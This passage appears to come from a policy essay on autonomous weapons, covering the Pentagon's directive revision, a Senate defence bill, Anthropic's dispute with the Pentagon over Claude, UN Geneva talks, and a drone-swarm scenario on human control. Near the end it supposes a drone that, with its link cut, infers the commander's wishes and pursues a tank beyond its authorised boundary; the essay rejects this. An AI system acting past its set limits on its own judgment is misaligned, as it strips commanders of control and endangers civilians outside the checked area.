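Some of those pressing for an update wanted more rules. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, told a hearing in May that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that it needed updating, and cited new capabilities, enemy threats and lessons from the war with Iran. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that he wanted policy to distinguish levels of risk, from clearing mines to intercepting hypersonic missiles. That is sensible, and the four exemptions already do it to a small extent.

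In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, warned that a rushed revision could lead to strikes on American troops, allies and civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American bases, so that its government expels American forces or closes its airspace to them. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) attacks the memorandum more broadly, saying that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

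Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack their own side, but the Patriot shootdowns happened anyway. Their interest in avoiding harm to foreign civilians is weaker.

The deadline passed on 3 September. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August. No published revision has appeared since, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon could also have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

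### The 2027 defence bill

Congress can set limits that a defence secretary cannot waive. The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests.

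The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill, so these were still proposals. Because the draft left "appropriate" undefined, it would give the Pentagon's flexible phrase legal force without making it stricter. The reporting duties might achieve more, since outsiders now learn about failures mainly from leaks, as they did after Minab. A record of incidents would show whether the department's idea of appropriate judgment works.

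### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to supply the Pentagon under a contract that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove important to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no person involved, and would put troops and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

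Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that the law and their own policy already set the limits. They objected to a supplier having a say in military operations. A commander in combat can't stop to ask whether a company considers a particular use "fully autonomous", a term whose meaning specialists dispute.

The clause would have restricted the Pentagon little in the short run if it had no plans for such weapons, and Anthropic hardly needed the clause if policy already ruled them out. Both sides were really arguing about what happens when policy changes, and the order to revise the directive came just over three months later. Anthropic's reasoning is strongest on reliability, because a developer knows a good deal about how its model fails. But how much risk to accept in war is a public question, and the Pentagon had the better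 claim to decide it, within limits set by Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, took roughly this position at the May hearing. She did not think a private company should "get to decide what the rules are" and wanted Congress to set them (Military Times).

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The published terms bar OpenAI's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That restriction could be narrow, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

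Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation. Neither ruling settled the underlying dispute. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise the first day of strikes on Iran, on 28 February. This was targeting support, which Anthropic's two exclusions did not cover.

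The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. As Mondaq summarises it, contracts must ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that national security agencies rely on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Suppliers can still refuse to sell to the military, but they will find it much harder to attach conditions to a sale.

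### The Geneva talks

International negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

The experts' report of September 2026 had already given the talks a shared description: a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Governments could disagree about whether supervised weapons meet the last condition. If an operator watches a gun fire and decides not to stop it, one government could count that decision as human intervention, while another could say that nobody intervened, which is how the American definition treats it.

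The convention's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, was meant to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine has tested such weapons itself but may still want a rule that binds its enemy.

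The talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Diplomats told reporters that Russia's procedural objections had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site. The states eventually gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", but regretted that the disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well states follow the existing convention (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

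The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must write an instrument instead of only discussing its elements. But the same states can block it in 2028. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, which votes by majority, or negotiate among themselves, as states did over landmines. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. Such a process would probably produce stricter rules, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out of it.

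### Fifty drones, one area, one hour

Suppose a commander sends 50 attack drones into a marked area of four square kilometres for an hour to attack armoured vehicles. A reconnaissance flight has just seen tanks there and no civilians. The drones choose their own targets, and one supervisor can call off any attack as long as the radio link works.

The law of war permits attacks on enemy tanks and requires the commander to consider before launch what else the drones might hit. The standards differ on whether this is enough human control.

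Under the American directive, these drones are autonomous weapons when they attack, so the exemptions don't apply. Senior officials must approve them before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review. The commander may then launch them without approving each strike. But if officials approved the drones for open desert, the approval probably wouldn't cover using them in a town. Ordering the drones to attack only the particular tanks that the reconnaissance flight saw would be a semi-autonomous use, but a drone that has both modes still needs the senior review.

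Meaningful human control, as commonly defined, requires the supervisor to have time to intervene. Suppose each drone gives a ten-second warning before it attacks. If 50 attacks occur at random times over an hour, there is about a 13 percent chance that another warning will arrive before a given one runs out. If the drones find a column of tanks and all 50 attacks occur within five minutes, the chance rises to about 81 percent. A supervisor could therefore lose meaningful control when attacks come close together, even though the equipment is the same. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor has no control, and the commander can rely only on the limits set before launch.

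Armies use armoured ambulances, often built on the same chassis as their troop carriers. A drone that attacks one has followed the order exactly but fails the tracking condition, because it has not responded to a reason that any lawful commander has for holding fire. To meet the condition, the drones would need to recognise the red cross or crescent reliably, even when it is muddy or partly hidden. Whether the attack meets the tracing condition depends on the commander. A commander who has seen the drones' test results and knows how often they confuse such vehicles can answer for the attack. If the commander instead received an unexplained software update the night before, they may not be able to.

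Britain's formula could allow the mission, since setting the area, the time and the type of target may count as human involvement. The formula does not specify a maximum area. Meaningful human command would also allow the mission if the army had certified the drones for such missions and the commander had clearly stated the purpose and limits.

The standards differ even more if a tank drives 300 metres outside the boundary while the link is down. The American directive requires the drone to break off or get an operator's input, so without a link it has to break off. A drone that followed the robot ambulance's example might infer that the commander would want the tank destroyed, and pursue it. For a weapon, the American rule is clearly better, because the commander checked for civilians only inside the boundary.

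Now suppose a line of cars carrying families drives into the area after 20 minutes. The law requires commanders to do what is feasible to suspend an attack that has become unlawful. The commander can call the drones back only if the link is working. Otherwise, they will keep searching for targets to attack for another 40 minutes, based on outdated information about the area.

The commander could reduce this risk without a better link or better software by sending the drones in six waves of eight or nine and looking at the area again before each launch. Each wave would have ten minutes to search, so no drone would act on information much more than ten minutes old. This would give supporters of meaningful human control much of what they want, and the commander would answer for six decisions instead of one. But six small waves are easier to shoot down than one large one, and the crews of tanks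 that survive the first wave will know that more are coming.
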